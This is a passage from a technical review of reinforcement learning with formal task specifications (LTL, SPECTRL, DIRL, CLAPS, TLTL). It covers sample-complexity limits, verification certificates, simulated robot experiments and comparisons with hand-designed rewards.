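The average reward per step over an endless run works better. For "reach q", a machine with two states gives 0 until the agent arrives and 1 at every step from then on. The long-run average is 1 for a run that reaches q and 0 for one that doesn't, so its expected value equals the probability of satisfying the task. In the example, a₁ gets 0.9 and a₂ gets 1. For a safety task, the machine gives 1 until the first violation and 0 from then on. The same construction extends to any SPECTRL specification on infinite trajectories, because a finite automaton can detect the first moment of success.

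Tasks that never finish are harder. Alur and colleagues show that no reward machine that reads only the predicates can correctly translate "b holds infinitely often". A robot that returns to b once every million steps satisfies this formula, but its average reward is nearly the same as if it never returned. A policy that visits b constantly but has a small chance of getting stuck at the start can therefore earn a higher average reward than one that always keeps returning to b but does so rarely.

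*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows that a reward machine can translate an objective into average rewards if it can also read the environment's states and actions. Any policy that is optimal for those rewards is then optimal for the objective. The result covers all ω-regular objectives, the conditions on infinite sequences that a finite automaton can check, which include every LTL formula. The machine needs memory because some objectives can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current transition. For example, suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits the station and then parks forever would get the same average reward as one that parks in the same place without ever visiting.

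The machine in the 2024 proof records every transition the agent has seen so far. It uses this record to find where the agent could stay forever and satisfy the formula. It gives a reward of 1 for each step in which the agent stays in such a place and takes the action prescribed for its current state. A policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best satisfaction probability.

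The drawback is the machine's size. A world with 100 states and 4 actions in each has at least 400 transitions, which form more than 10¹²⁰ sets. A program would need to store only the current set, but the agent would still have to learn what to do for each set it encounters. If the user knows in advance which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities, the machine needs only about as many states as the formula's automaton.

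### How many samples are enough

A correct reward is of little use if the agent needs unlimited attempts to learn from it. The usual standard is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. The user picks a tolerance ε and an acceptable chance of failure δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must find a policy within ε of the best one after N samples, where N depends only on ε, δ, the specification and the numbers of states and actions, not on P. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

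Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, show why "eventually reach h" has no such guarantee. An agent has two actions. One leads to h with probability p at each try, the other leads to a dead end with the same probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The agent doesn't know which action is which. Repeating the right one reaches h with probability 1, and repeating the wrong one never does. Until the agent has seen at least one escape, it can only guess, and the chance of seeing one in N tries is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Any algorithm with the guarantee therefore needs

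N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1 and p = 0.001, this is about 1,600 samples. For p = 0.000001, it is about 1.6 million, and it grows without limit as p shrinks. Since N may not depend on p, no value of N is enough for every p.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every LTL formula that isn't finitary, meaning that no fixed number of steps always settles whether it is true. For each such formula, they build a pair of environments with the same hidden choice. They also prove the converse, that every finitary formula has an algorithm with a PAC guarantee. When they ran existing LTL learning algorithms on the two-action example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

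Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility for safety tasks. Suppose a robot must never fall and can stand on either of two ledges. One is solid, and the other has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crumbling at each step. The weak ledge will eventually crumble, so the robot's probability of satisfying the task is 1 on the solid ledge and 0 on the weak one. But after sampling the weak ledge 10,000 times, the robot still has about a 90% chance of never having seen it crumble.

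They trace the problem to a lack of robustness, which here is unrelated to the score for how well a trajectory satisfies a formula. An objective is robust if the best policy for a slightly wrong model of the environment is still nearly the best in the real one. Discounted rewards are robust because tiny errors in the probabilities have little time to add up before the rewards fade. Safety tasks are not robust. For example, the best policy on a solid ledge is to stay. But if a model gives the ledge a tiny chance of crumbling at each step, and a jump an equally tiny chance of success, the best policy in that model is to jump, which in reality is always fatal.

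Therefore, no sampling-based reduction from safety to discounted rewards can be robust if each step of the new environment takes at most one step in the old one. In a robust reduction, near-optimal policies for the reward would be near-optimal for the task, so the task would be robust too, which it isn't. Adding a monitor to the state therefore can't solve the problem.

### What a time limit changes for SPECTRL

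Yang and colleagues list SPECTRL among the languages that allow PAC guarantees. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) disagree, saying that SPECTRL goes beyond the finitary formulas because avoidance isn't finitary. The two papers use different definitions of success. The impossibility results apply if a trajectory may succeed after any finite time, as in the 2021 definition for abstract graphs, but not if the task ends at a known horizon H, as in the 2019 definition. Under the 2021 definition they apply even without avoidance, because `achieve reach h` is the task in Yang and colleagues' example.

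A time limit helps because events that are hard to observe because they are rare also become unimportant. With H = 100 and p = 0.000001, even the right action reaches h with a probability of at most 0.0001. An agent that picks the wrong action therefore loses at most 0.0001, which keeps it within any reasonable ε of the best.

The step limit also changes which policy is best. In the four-state counterexample, where waiting has a 0.001 chance of moving on at each step, an agent with 100 steps reaches the goal about 9% of the time by waiting and 90% of the time by taking the risk, so the risky action is now correct. Discounting would have led to the same choice, but here the user has stated the deadline and can change it.

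With a known horizon, the undiscounted sparse reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure is also correct in every environment. So the shaped reward fails in random environments because it gives partial credit, and this failure is avoidable.

The positive theorem has limited practical use because it assumes finitely many states and actions, and its bound grows with their number. If the robot's floor measures 10 by 10 metres, dividing it into 10-centimetre squares and the fuel into 100 levels gives a million states, before adding any registers. Researchers have mostly tried SPECTRL on tasks with continuous states, using neural network policies, which the theorem doesn't cover.

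### Guarantees that ask for less

Some algorithms support the full logic but have a weaker guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that an agent can learn every LTL objective in the limit, which Alur and colleagues had left as an open problem. Its algorithm solves a series of ordinary discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the tolerance is 1/k and the allowed chance of failure is 1/k². These chances have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. The discount factor eventually becomes high enough for the environment, however long its waits are. From some round on, every policy the algorithm learns is optimal, but there is no way to tell when that round has been reached.

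Other guarantees require partial knowledge of the environment. Alur and colleagues list algorithms with PAC bounds that apply when the user knows the smallest non-zero transition probability, or which transitions are possible. In the example with two actions, an agent that knew p was at least 0.001 could work out how long to keep trying.

Many practical methods have a parameter that should be "large enough". In a reduction that Hahn and colleagues published in 2019, for example, the agent moves to an end state with probability 1 − λ whenever it visits an accepting state of the formula's automaton. For λ close enough to 1, maximising the chance of reaching the end state also maximises the satisfaction probability. How close depends on the transition probabilities P, so users pick a high value without knowing whether it is high enough. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives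 are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes this as a common pattern, in which the method matches the LTL formula only at a limit that the parameter can't reach.

The same paper gives a condition under which PAC learning is possible. Roughly, for any tolerance, one must be able to compute a number of steps after which the rest of the trajectory can change the objective's value by no more than that tolerance. Discounted rewards meet this condition, but "eventually reach h" doesn't, since success can come at any time. Jothimurugan concludes from the hardness results that languages like LTL are not well suited to reinforcement learning, and suggests versions of LTL with time discounting. These provide a guarantee, but for an objective that again values early success more than late success.

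*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) instead keeps long-run averages and applies them to continuing tasks, which are not divided into episodes. It also treats objectives in which the agent's first priority is to satisfy the specification and its second is to maximise an average reward. Alur and colleagues conclude that average rewards can't have a general PAC guarantee either, because they can express a safety task exactly.

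### Multiplying guarantees along an abstract graph

Checking a finished controller doesn't require proving that it is the best possible, and the checker may use a model of the environment. Žikelić and colleagues check controllers against SPECTRL specifications with a method called CLAPS. It compiles the specification into an abstract graph, whose nodes are regions to reach and whose edges are reach-avoid tasks, and trains a separate neural network policy for each edge it needs.

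Along with each policy, CLAPS learns a function V that gives every state a number of at least 0 and serves as a certificate. V must meet three further conditions:

- It is at most 1 wherever the edge can start.
- It is at least λ in every unsafe state, for some λ greater than 1.
- Wherever V is at most λ and the agent hasn't reached the target, the next step lowers V on average by at least some fixed amount.

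V behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with at most £1, loses on average in each game and can't go into debt. The chance that the gambler ever holds £λ is at most 1/λ. The gambler also can't play for ever, because the money would run out. The agent must therefore end up in the target or in an unsafe state, and it reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

Žikelić and colleagues improved this bound. The agent moves only a limited distance Δ per step and V has a limited slope L, so V needs at least about N = (λ − 1)/(LΔ) steps to climb from 1 to λ. If V also shrinks on average by a factor c at each step, the bound rises to 1 − cᴺ/λ. With c = 0.99, L = 5 and Δ = 0.1, the bound rises from 90% to about 92% for λ = 10, and from 99% to almost 99.9% for λ = 100.

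CLAPS multiplies the edges' bounds along each path from the start to the final node and picks the path with the highest product. The failures of different edges don't have to be independent, because each bound holds from every state in the edge's starting region, wherever in that region the previous policy left the agent. The path is fixed in advance, so the agent can't switch to the other branch of an `or` when it gets new information.

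The test environment was a 3-by-3-unit square divided by walls into nine rooms. The state is the agent's two-dimensional position, and random noise disturbs every step. When Žikelić and colleagues trained one policy for the whole trip from corner to corner, the agent sometimes hit a wall, and they could prove nothing about the policy. Using the rooms as intermediate goals and up to four hours of computing per edge, they obtained bounds between 57.7% and 75.1% for nine edges. The best path has three edges and a bound of 33.0%.

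This is a lower bound, and the real success rate may be much higher. In the runs that Žikelić and colleagues plotted, the agent never entered an unsafe area. But multiplying the bounds for each edge gives a weak overall bound for long tasks. Ten edges at 75% each would give less than 6%, and a bound of 90% over ten edges would need almost 99% on each.

The method also requires the exact function that computes the next state, the noise distribution, and a bounded state space. Ambadkar and colleagues' software refines a specification automatically by adding waypoints and narrowing regions. They prove that any trajectory that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original, so a bound for the refined version also holds for the original.

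### A race car on any track

In his thesis, Jothimurugan avoids the multiplication by proving that each piece of a task always succeeds. He works with a simulated F1/10 car, a small autonomous racer that must not touch the walls of its track. He builds tracks from five kinds of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. Each segment has a pre-region, where the car may enter, and a post-region, where it must leave.

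The proof has two conditions. First, from every state in a segment's pre-region, the car must reach the post-region within a limited time without crashing. Second, every post-region must fit inside the pre-region of whatever segment comes next. By induction, the car then drives safely through any sequence of these segments and keeps finishing segments forever, and this guarantee does not weaken as the track gets longer. No finite SPECTRL specification could require the car to keep finishing segments forever.

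The car's state consists of four numbers, two for its position, one for its heading and one for its speed. Standard vehicle equations with known constants describe how they change. A neural network steers ten times a second, using 21 laser measurements of the distance to the walls. The real sensor has 1,081 rays, but the difficulty of the proof grows exponentially with the number of rays. The car can't directly sense which segment it is in, so six more small networks estimate this. The proof has to cover the controller's behaviour when their estimates are wrong, as they sometimes are.

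Jothimurugan's software found the regions by testing the trained controller and adjusting boxes around the results. The pre-region for the version with lasers is 8 centimetres wide and 24 long, with the heading correct to about a quarter of a degree and the speed fixed at 2.4 metres per second. He enlarged the regions slightly for the proof and split each turn into 1,000 checks, which took between 6 and 12 hours each on average. The checks for all four turns add up to about 36,500 hours, or 19 days on his 80-core machine if each check kept one core busy. When the controller received the exact state instead of laser measurements, each turn needed only 24 checks of less than five minutes each.

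The proof assumes perfect sensors and a model without random disturbances, so it doesn't cover a real car with a noisy laser or a slippery floor. The training rewards were designed by hand rather than derived from a specification, with separate terms for the stretches before, during and after each turn. Jothimurugan retried the procedure three or four times with different rewards until the proof succeeded. Because the proof applies only to the finished controller, a badly chosen reward could waste computing time but couldn't make an unsafe controller pass.

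## Simulation experiments on single specifications

The proofs in the previous section either assume finitely many states or apply to one finished controller. Only experiments can show whether neural networks learn SPECTRL tasks in a reasonable number of attempts. All the SPECTRL experiments were in simulation.

### A robot, an obstacle and seven tasks

In *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani tested the language mainly on a simulated robot that moves on a plane. At each step the robot picks a velocity of at most 1 in each coordinate, and the simulator adds this velocity and random noise to its position. The robot burns fuel in proportion to its speed and its distance from the vertical axis. It starts at (5, 0) with 7 units of fuel, and each run lasts 40 steps. The obstacle O is a square with corners at (4, 4) and (6, 6), directly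 between the start and the first goal at (5, 10).

All seven tasks include `ensuring avoid O`. The third column of the table gives the minimum number of steps a robot would need to finish without the noise. This minimum follows from the robot's top speed and the size of the goal regions.

| Task | Goals | Fewest steps | SPECTRL runs that came close to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | (5, 10) | 10 | 5 of 5 |
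| φ₂ | (5, 10), with fuel above zero | 10 | 5 of 5 |
| φ₃ | (5, 10), then (5, 0) | 19 | 5 of 5 |
| φ₄ | (5, 10) or (10, 0), then (10, 10) | 14 | 5 of 5 |
| φ₅ | (5, 10), (5, 0), (10, 0) | 23 | 5 of 5 |
| φ₆ | (5, 10), (5, 0), (10, 0), (10, 10) | 32 | 4 of 5 |
| φ₇ | (5, 10), (5, 0), (10, 0), (10, 10), (0, 0) | 41 | 4 of 5 |

The learner was augmented random search, with a small network for each monitor state (two layers of 30 neurons). Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani compared SPECTRL with three baselines:

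- **TLTL** used the quantitative semantics directly as the reward, with the same learning algorithm.
- **Constrained cross-entropy (CCE)**, a method by Wen and Topcu, lets the user state the objective and the safety constraints separately.
- **Unshaped SPECTRL** kept the task monitor but used the raw reward, which is −∞ for any unfinished task.

TLTL did about as well as SPECTRL on φ₁, φ₃ and φ₄, at least in some runs, but took longer to learn φ₁ and φ₄. CCE did worse when φ₂ added a fuel constraint to the obstacle. The shortest path around the right side of the obstacle uses about 5 of the robot's 7 units of fuel, so the robot runs out only if it wanders. TLTL and CCE both did poorly on φ₅, φ₆ and φ₇. Unshaped SPECTRL could learn only if the random search happened to find a policy that already completed the task, which is very unlikely when there are several goals in a row.

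Under the published settings, the horizon is too short for φ₇. The robot needs at least 10 steps to get near (5, 10), then 9, 4, 9 and 9 more for the other goals, or 41 in total, plus the detour around O on the last leg. Noise might save a step or two in some runs, but not in nearly all of them. The experiment presumably used a longer horizon for this task or differed from the description in some other setting. Jothimurugan's 2023 thesis gives the same numbers.

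### "At least 97%"

According to the paper's introduction, SPECTRL learned policies that solve every task with a success rate of at least 97%. The plots support this less strongly than they seem to, because Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani trained five times, dropped the best and worst runs, and averaged the remaining three to produce each curve.

On φ₆ and φ₇, one run in five fell short, and dropping the best and worst runs removes it. If that run had ended at 50% and the other four at 100%, the average of all five would be 90%, while the average of the middle three would be 100%. The error bars also cover only the middle three runs, so they understate how much the results vary.

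The submitted version apparently averaged all five runs, since one of the reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper mentions this and asks for error bars. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani added the error bars and explained in their response, also on the NeurIPS site, that they had dropped the two runs to exclude outliers. They conceded the variance was "sometimes high" but said SPECTRL still consistently outperformed the baselines.

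The 97% figure can still describe the policy a user ends up with, because someone with a simulator can train five times, measure each policy's success rate and keep the best one. But the figure does not describe what to expect from a single training run on the longer tasks, where the text reports that four runs out of five succeeded.

### Baselines without memory

TLTL and CCE each trained one network that took only the robot's position and fuel as input, while SPECTRL's policy also received the monitor state. On the longer tasks, the comparison therefore varies both the reward and the memory.

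A memoryless policy can solve φ₃, in which the robot goes to (5, 10) and back. The specification does not require the robot to stop at the end, so it can drive up one side of the obstacle and down the other, and keep circling. This may be why TLTL learned φ₃ in some runs.

φ₅ seems to need memory at (5, 0), where the right action changes once the robot has been to (5, 10). But the robot only has to come back to within 1 unit of (5, 0). A memoryless policy could go up the left side of the obstacle, come down the right side, cut through the corner of the goal region at about (5.9, 0.9), and turn right towards (10, 0). It would never need two different actions at the same place. So memory isn't strictly necessary for φ₅, but without it the learner has to find a much more particular route.

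The unshaped baseline had the monitor but still failed on the long tasks, so memory alone was not enough. No baseline combined the monitor with TLTL's reward, so the experiments can't separate the benefit of memory from the benefit of SPECTRL's credit for finished stages.

One reviewer suggested that a small change could give TLTL the extra history it needed. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani replied that nobody had previously been able to make that change automatically, and that their own construction could be adapted to TLTL formulas. This is a good argument for the compiler, but it doesn't show how much of the gap in the plots would remain after the change.

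Jothimurugan et al. told a reviewer who asked about LSTMs that, without the shaped reward, even an LSTM that tracked the task's stages perfectly would do much worse than SPECTRL. The results of the unshaped baseline support this claim if the LSTM is rewarded only for finishing the task. An LSTM trained on TLTL's reward would be a fairer test, but they did not run one.

### Cart-pole and longer sequences

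The second environment was cart-pole, where the usual aim is only to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. Here the cart also had to move right to position 0.5 and then back to 0, while keeping the pole within π/15 (12 degrees) of vertical. SPECTRL learned the task, TLTL learned it more slowly, and CCE did not learn it. The learning curves are averages over three runs.

The cart's velocity is part of its state, so a memoryless policy can distinguish the outward trip from the return trip. This probably explains why TLTL could solve this two-stage task, and it makes cart-pole a weak test of memory.

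Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani also plotted the average number of training samples against the number of semicolons in the specification, using φ₁, φ₃, φ₅, φ₆ and φ₇. They concluded that SPECTRL "scales well" based on these five tasks, each adding one goal to the previous one, on an open plane with one obstacle that the robot can drive through.

### The reviewers' objections

The most critical reviewer in 2019 questioned whether SPECTRL enabled anything that was not already possible. The reviewer found the tasks relatively simple and noted that TLTL's developers had used a real robot arm. The reviewer also asked for two more baselines: curiosity-driven exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, and a plain reward for each subgoal.

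Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani replied that curiosity helps when goals are hard to find, whereas an agent in their tasks may know how to reach every goal and still not visit them in the right order. They said standard benchmarks with more complicated physics mostly test short-term control, such as running in a straight line. They also rejected the subgoal baseline because someone would have to decide how to weigh subgoals against constraint violations and how to stop the agent from collecting the same reward twice.

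Those difficulties are real in general but small in these seven tasks. A counter for the goals already reached, the distance to the next goal and a penalty for entering O would have made a reasonable hand-designed reward for φ₇. The experiments don't compare SPECTRL with such a reward, so they show that it beats other ways of learning from formulas, but not that it beats a reward designed by a competent engineer.

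A third reviewer wanted baselines for cart-pole, which the submission lacked. In its summary, also from NeurIPS (2019), the program committee leaned towards acceptance but named the cart-pole results as the main outstanding issue. The published version includes the missing curves.

### From the task monitor to an abstract graph

SPECTRL's learner has to improve every stage of a task at once, using only one number per run. Jothimurugan says in his thesis that the approach in principle exposes a task's structure to the learner, but trains with an off-the-shelf algorithm that doesn't use that structure. DIRL, which Jothimurugan and colleagues published in 2021, trains a separate policy for each piece of the task and plans a route through the pieces.

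Like CLAPS, it starts by compiling the specification into an abstract graph, with regions as nodes and reach-avoid tasks as edges. There is one rule per operator:

- `achieve b` gives a start node, an edge, and a final node whose region is the set of states where b holds.
- `φ ensuring b` keeps φ's graph but adds b to the constraint on every edge. It also shrinks the region of every node after the start to the states where b holds.
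- `φ₁ ; φ₂` removes the start node of φ₂'s graph. It draws edges from each final node of φ₁'s graph to every node that the removed start node led to.
- `φ₁ or φ₂` merges the two start nodes into one.

For the robot that must reach q and then p, the graph is a chain of three nodes (start, near q and near p), while the monitor has four states and several registers. The graph needs no registers because each edge is a separate learning problem, and the planner requires only the robot's success rate on each edge.

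An edge between two stages inherits constraints from both. In `(reach q ensuring b); (reach p ensuring c)`, the robot leaves q under constraint b and may switch to constraint c at any later step, as the Boolean semantics allows. A path along the edge is safe if it satisfies b up to some switching point and c after it. Jothimurugan and colleagues proved that an infinite trajectory satisfies the specification exactly when it follows some path through the graph from the start node to a final node and is safe on every edge.

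### Edge costs and the search

If the policy DIRL trains for an edge succeeds with probability P, the edge has weight −log P, which is 0 for a policy that always succeeds and grows without limit as P approaches 0. Adding these weights along a path corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the lowest total weight is the one most likely to succeed. Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm can find this path once the weights are known.

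The costs are not known in advance, and they depend on the order of training. A policy for the edge from q to p must start wherever the previous policy leaves the robot in the region around q. If it was trained from other places in that region, it might fail when the two policies run one after the other. DIRL therefore trains the policy for an edge only when the search reaches the node where the edge begins, starting from states that the earlier policies reach.

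Take a task from the 2021 paper's 9-Rooms environment, a square building with three rooms on each side. The agent starts in the bottom-left room and must go to the top-left or the bottom-right room, and then to the top-right one. An obstacle lies on the way to the top-left room, and walls block the direct route from bottom-right to top-right. Suppose that the trained policies would have these success rates:

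| Edge | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| start → top-left | 80% | 0.22 |
| start → bottom-right | 95% | 0.05 |
| top-left → top-right | 90% | 0.11 |
| bottom-right → top-right | 30% | 1.20 |

DIRL first trains the two edges that leave the start. The bottom-right room then has the lowest cost, 0.05, so DIRL trains the edge from there to the top-right room and finds a complete route with a cost of 1.25. The top-left room has the next lowest cost, 0.22, and training its outgoing edge gives a route with a cost of 0.33. The top-right room now has the lowest cost of the remaining nodes, and the search ends because it is a final node. The chosen route succeeds with probability 0.8 · 0.9 = 72%, compared with 28.5% for the route through the bottom-right room.

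A learner that took the easier first step would have gone to the bottom-right room. SPECTRL's shaped reward could encourage this mistake, because it gives the same credit for finishing the first stage in either room.

In this example DIRL trained all four edges. If the policy for the first edge to the top-left room had succeeded only 25% of the time, that edge would have had a cost of 1.39. The search would then have reached the top-right room at a cost of 1.25 and stopped, without training the edge from top-left to top-right. Skipping that edge could not have missed a better route, because even with a perfect policy for it, the route through the top-left room would have succeeded at most 25% of the time.

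Jothimurugan and colleagues proved that the combined policy satisfies the specification with probability at least exp(−c), where c is the cost of the chosen path. Each edge's success rate is conditional on success at the earlier edges, so the product of the rates is the probability of completing the path edge by edge. The true probability of satisfaction can be higher, because a run that doesn't complete the path this way may still satisfy the specification another way.

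CLAPS multiplies success rates in the same way but proves each one, whereas DIRL estimates them from sampled runs, so DIRL's bound is only as accurate as those estimates. Dijkstra's algorithm guarantees the shortest path only when edge weights are fixed. In DIRL, the weight of an edge depends on how the agent reached it, and Jothimurugan and colleagues describe the search order as an effective heuristic.

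Each edge has its own shaped reward, which the agent receives at every step. It is the value of the target predicate, plus a penalty when the agent breaks the edge's constraint. The policy that maximizes this reward is not guaranteed to be the most reliable one for the edge. But the planner uses the measured success rate instead of the reward, so a poorly shaped reward makes it underestimate how reliably the agent could complete the edge rather than overrate a bad policy.

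### Rooms and a robot arm

Jothimurugan and colleagues compared DIRL with SPECTRL, TLTL, R-AVI (an earlier hierarchical method) and two algorithms for reward machines. These were QRM, which learns a separate value function for each machine state, and HRM, a hierarchical variant. They also tested a version of each that reuses every sample for several machine states. They wrote the reward machines by hand and gave them continuous rewards.

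In 9-Rooms, most methods did reasonably well when the agent had to reach either of two corners, or one corner while avoiding an obstacle. When it had to go through one of two corners to a third, every baseline except R-AVI failed. When the obstacle was added to this task, R-AVI failed too.

The harder tests used a building with 16 rooms. Jothimurugan and colleagues built their tasks from segments. In each segment, the agent must reach the diagonally opposite room by passing through either of the other two corners of the rectangle between them. The shortest task was half a segment, a choice between two rooms, and the longest was four segments. None of the baselines got beyond one segment, while DIRL learned good policies for all five tasks, both with all doors open and with many blocked.

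The longest task has 16 edges and 16 possible routes, each eight stages long. For a route to succeed 90% of the time, each stage has to succeed about 98.7% of the time. DIRL needed roughly the same number of samples for each edge, so its total sample count grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges.

SPECTRL failed after one segment, although it had succeeded with five goals in a row in 2019. The walls are one likely reason, because they make straight-line distance a much poorer guide than it was on the open plane. This supports the reviewer's doubt that the 2019 tasks were hard enough. Jothimurugan and colleagues give two other reasons: SPECTRL doesn't break the learning problem into simpler ones, and it doesn't plan at the level of rooms.

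They give a similar explanation for the reward machine results, saying the cause is "likely" that QRM and HRM do no planning at the higher level. Poorly chosen rewards could also have contributed, because the people who wrote the rewards were testing a competing method. The result does show that continuous rewards for each stage were not enough by themselves.

The comparison was careful in several ways. The baselines had longer episodes because each episode had to cover the whole task, and the curves average all ten runs. R-AVI received DIRL's graph and regions, and its curves show the probability of reaching the last region, which can only overstate its success. It requires regions that don't overlap, so it could run on only some tasks. However, the simulated agent moves exactly as commanded and only its starting position is random, so the rooms experiments provide little evidence of how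 DIRL handles randomness.

The last environment was a simulated Fetch robot arm that picks up a block. The state has 25 dimensions and the actions have four, three for the gripper's target position and one for its width. In the simplest task the arm must get near the block, hold it, lift it and bring it to a goal. In the hardest, it must then choose between two pairs of goal positions and visit one pair in order. DIRL learned all three tasks, though the one with the choice took longer, and the baselines were ineffective. Each learning curve is an average of five runs.

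The predicates encode part of the solution to grasping. "Near the block" holds only when the gripper is wide open, lined up with the block and slightly above it, a position from which grasping is easy. Whoever wrote the predicate had to know that this was a useful intermediate position. The baselines had the same predicates, so the comparison is fair, but the arm did not learn to grasp from a request as simple as "put the block there".

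### What DIRL assumes

DIRL assumes that training can restart from any state the agent has already visited. A simulator can do this by saving the state, but a real robot can't. Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest running the policies already learned for the earlier stages to bring the agent back to the right region. This works, but if every stage lasts 20 steps, practising the eighth stage requires 140 steps of travel for each 20 steps of practice, and more if an earlier stage fails.

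DIRL also chooses one path through the graph before the run begins, and the finished policy follows it. But the best path may depend on where in a region the agent arrives, or on something it learns on the way. In the earlier example with the letter and the parcel, DIRL would commit to one delivery and succeed only half the time, as SPECTRL's policy does. Jothimurugan and colleagues expect that a modified algorithm could fix this.

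A third drawback is that the user sets the number of training episodes for each edge, and DIRL runs all of them even when training on that edge is making no progress.

### Later comparisons

Other groups have since run DIRL as a baseline, which is a better test than its developers' own results. In *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shukla, Wright and colleagues (2024) use a grid world where an agent must fetch one of two keys, open a door and reach a goal without touching lava. DIRL reached a 94% success rate after 5.5 million steps, while QRM was at 5% after 50 million. This agrees with the 2021 finding that learning a separate policy for each edge beats learning over the whole machine. Shukla and colleagues' own method, LSTS, which shifts training towards promising edges, needed half as many steps as DIRL.

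DIRL does worse in larger buildings. On randomly generated layouts with 100 rooms, Ambadkar and colleagues found that its success rate stalled at about 20%, but reached about 60% when their software refined the specification during training. They calculated these rates by multiplying the measured success rates of the edges, so a low rate on one edge makes the overall rate low. In the same study, LSTS failed completely on the later edges of a 100-room task, so it did not keep the advantage over DIRL that it had in the small grid world.

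These studies use different environments, budgets and implementations, so their results can't be combined into one ranking. *SpecRLBench* (April 2026) describes the same problem across the field and provides 19 shared environments for navigation and manipulation. It tests five methods, all of which learn from LTL formulas or automata, but does not test SPECTRL or DIRL.

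## Comparisons with hand-designed rewards

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani did not include a hand-designed reward among SPECTRL's baselines in 2019. The DIRL tests came slightly closer, because Jothimurugan and colleagues wrote the rewards for the competing reward machines by hand. An engineer would want to know whether writing a formula works better than spending the same time tuning a reward, and the evidence on this comes from related methods, mainly TLTL and HPRS.

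Comparisons with hand-designed rewards depend on how much effort went into designing the reward and on what the researchers measured. Rewards on different scales can't be compared directly, and a policy tends to look good when it is scored by the reward it was trained on.

### TLTL on a simulated arm

Li and colleagues ran the first of these comparisons in 2016, using a simulated three-joint arm that moves in a plane and has random noise added to its velocity commands. In the first task, the hand must reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. The hand-designed rewards were the weighted sum of distances and the fixed points (+5 at the goal, −2 in an obstacle) described earlier.

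The second task is the one with goals R, G and B in a fixed order and three obstacles. Here the fixed points are +5 for visiting goals in the right order, −5 for the wrong order and −2 for being in an obstacle. The weighted reward at each step is

−c₁ · (distance to the next goal) + c₂ · (distances to the other two goals) + c₃ · (distances to the obstacles).

Li and colleagues gave the hand-designed rewards two advantages. They ran a grid search over the weights and reported the best result. They also trained policies on these rewards with a second version of the learning algorithm, which evaluates each action only by the rewards that follow it and so can't work with TLTL's end-of-run reward. They trained every combination with four random seeds, for 200 rounds on the first task and 500 on the second.

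TLTL learned fastest and ended highest on both tasks. A well-tuned weighted reward came close on the first task. On the second, TLTL did much better than the alternatives, and the reward that gave fixed points was too sparse for the arm to learn anything useful.

The weighted reward for the second task has a flaw that may explain part of the margin. If the three goals are 1 unit apart and the hand is just outside R, about 0.2 from its centre, the reward is roughly −0.2c₁ + 2c₂, ignoring the obstacles. When the hand enters R, the next goal becomes G, which is 1 unit away, and the reward drops to about −c₁ + 1.2c₂. The reward can recover as the hand moves to G, but it never exceeds its value just outside R. The best policy is therefore to hover outside R for the rest of the run. This holds for all positive values of c₁ and c₂, so the grid search couldn't fix it. A fixed bonus for each completed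 goal could have fixed it, and an experienced designer would probably have added one.

The evaluation metric also favoured TLTL. Li and colleagues scored the trajectories from the hand-designed rewards by their TLTL robustness, the quantity that the TLTL policies had trained on. They argued that the meaning of a weighted reward depends on its weights, while a positive robustness guarantees that the arm did the task. This is a good reason to count the runs with positive robustness, but the learning curves show average robustness instead. A policy with a robustness of 0.05 in 95% of runs and −2 in the rest averages about −0.05, which is lower than the average of a policy that gets −0.01 every time and never succeeds.

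The formula for the second task, with its literal ban on pausing in a goal region, is also stricter than either opponent.

### Toast on a real robot

Li and colleagues then trained a Baxter robot arm to put a slice of bread in a toaster, making theirs one of the few comparisons on hardware. The robot had to reach the slot with the gripper closed and then open it. Each training run took 80 rounds of 10 attempts, and each attempt lasted about 6 seconds. They removed the toaster during training and treated its location as a forbidden region, so the arm could pass through it and be penalized.

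The hand-designed reward was

−c₁ · (distance to the slot) + c₂ · (distance to the toaster) − c₃ · (gripper error).

The gripper error is the gap between the gripper's position, which runs from 0 (closed) to 100 (open), and its target. The target is 0 until the hand has been within 3 centimetres of the slot, and 100 from then on. Li and colleagues tuned the three weights by hand because an exhaustive search was not feasible on a physical robot. Trying five values for each weight would have taken 125 training runs, or about 167 hours of arm movement.

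They tested each finished policy 10 times. The TLTL policy succeeded every time, while the other policy never learned when to open the gripper. Ten successes are encouraging but too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since a policy that worked 75% of the time would have about a 1 in 18 chance of succeeding 10 times in a row.

Li and colleagues blame the weights, which is plausible given the formula. Distances are in metres, so with equal weights a gripper that is 1% off its target is penalized as much as a hand that is a metre from the slot. Reaching the slot can also lower the reward. If the gripper is still closed when its target switches to 100, the reward drops by 100c₃ in a single step, so the robot may do better to stop 4 centimetres away. The first two terms also reward moving the hand in nearly opposite directions, because the slot is in the toaster.

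TLTL doesn't need such weights, although Li and colleagues did have to rescale the gripper predicates to match the others.

### HPRS against expert rewards

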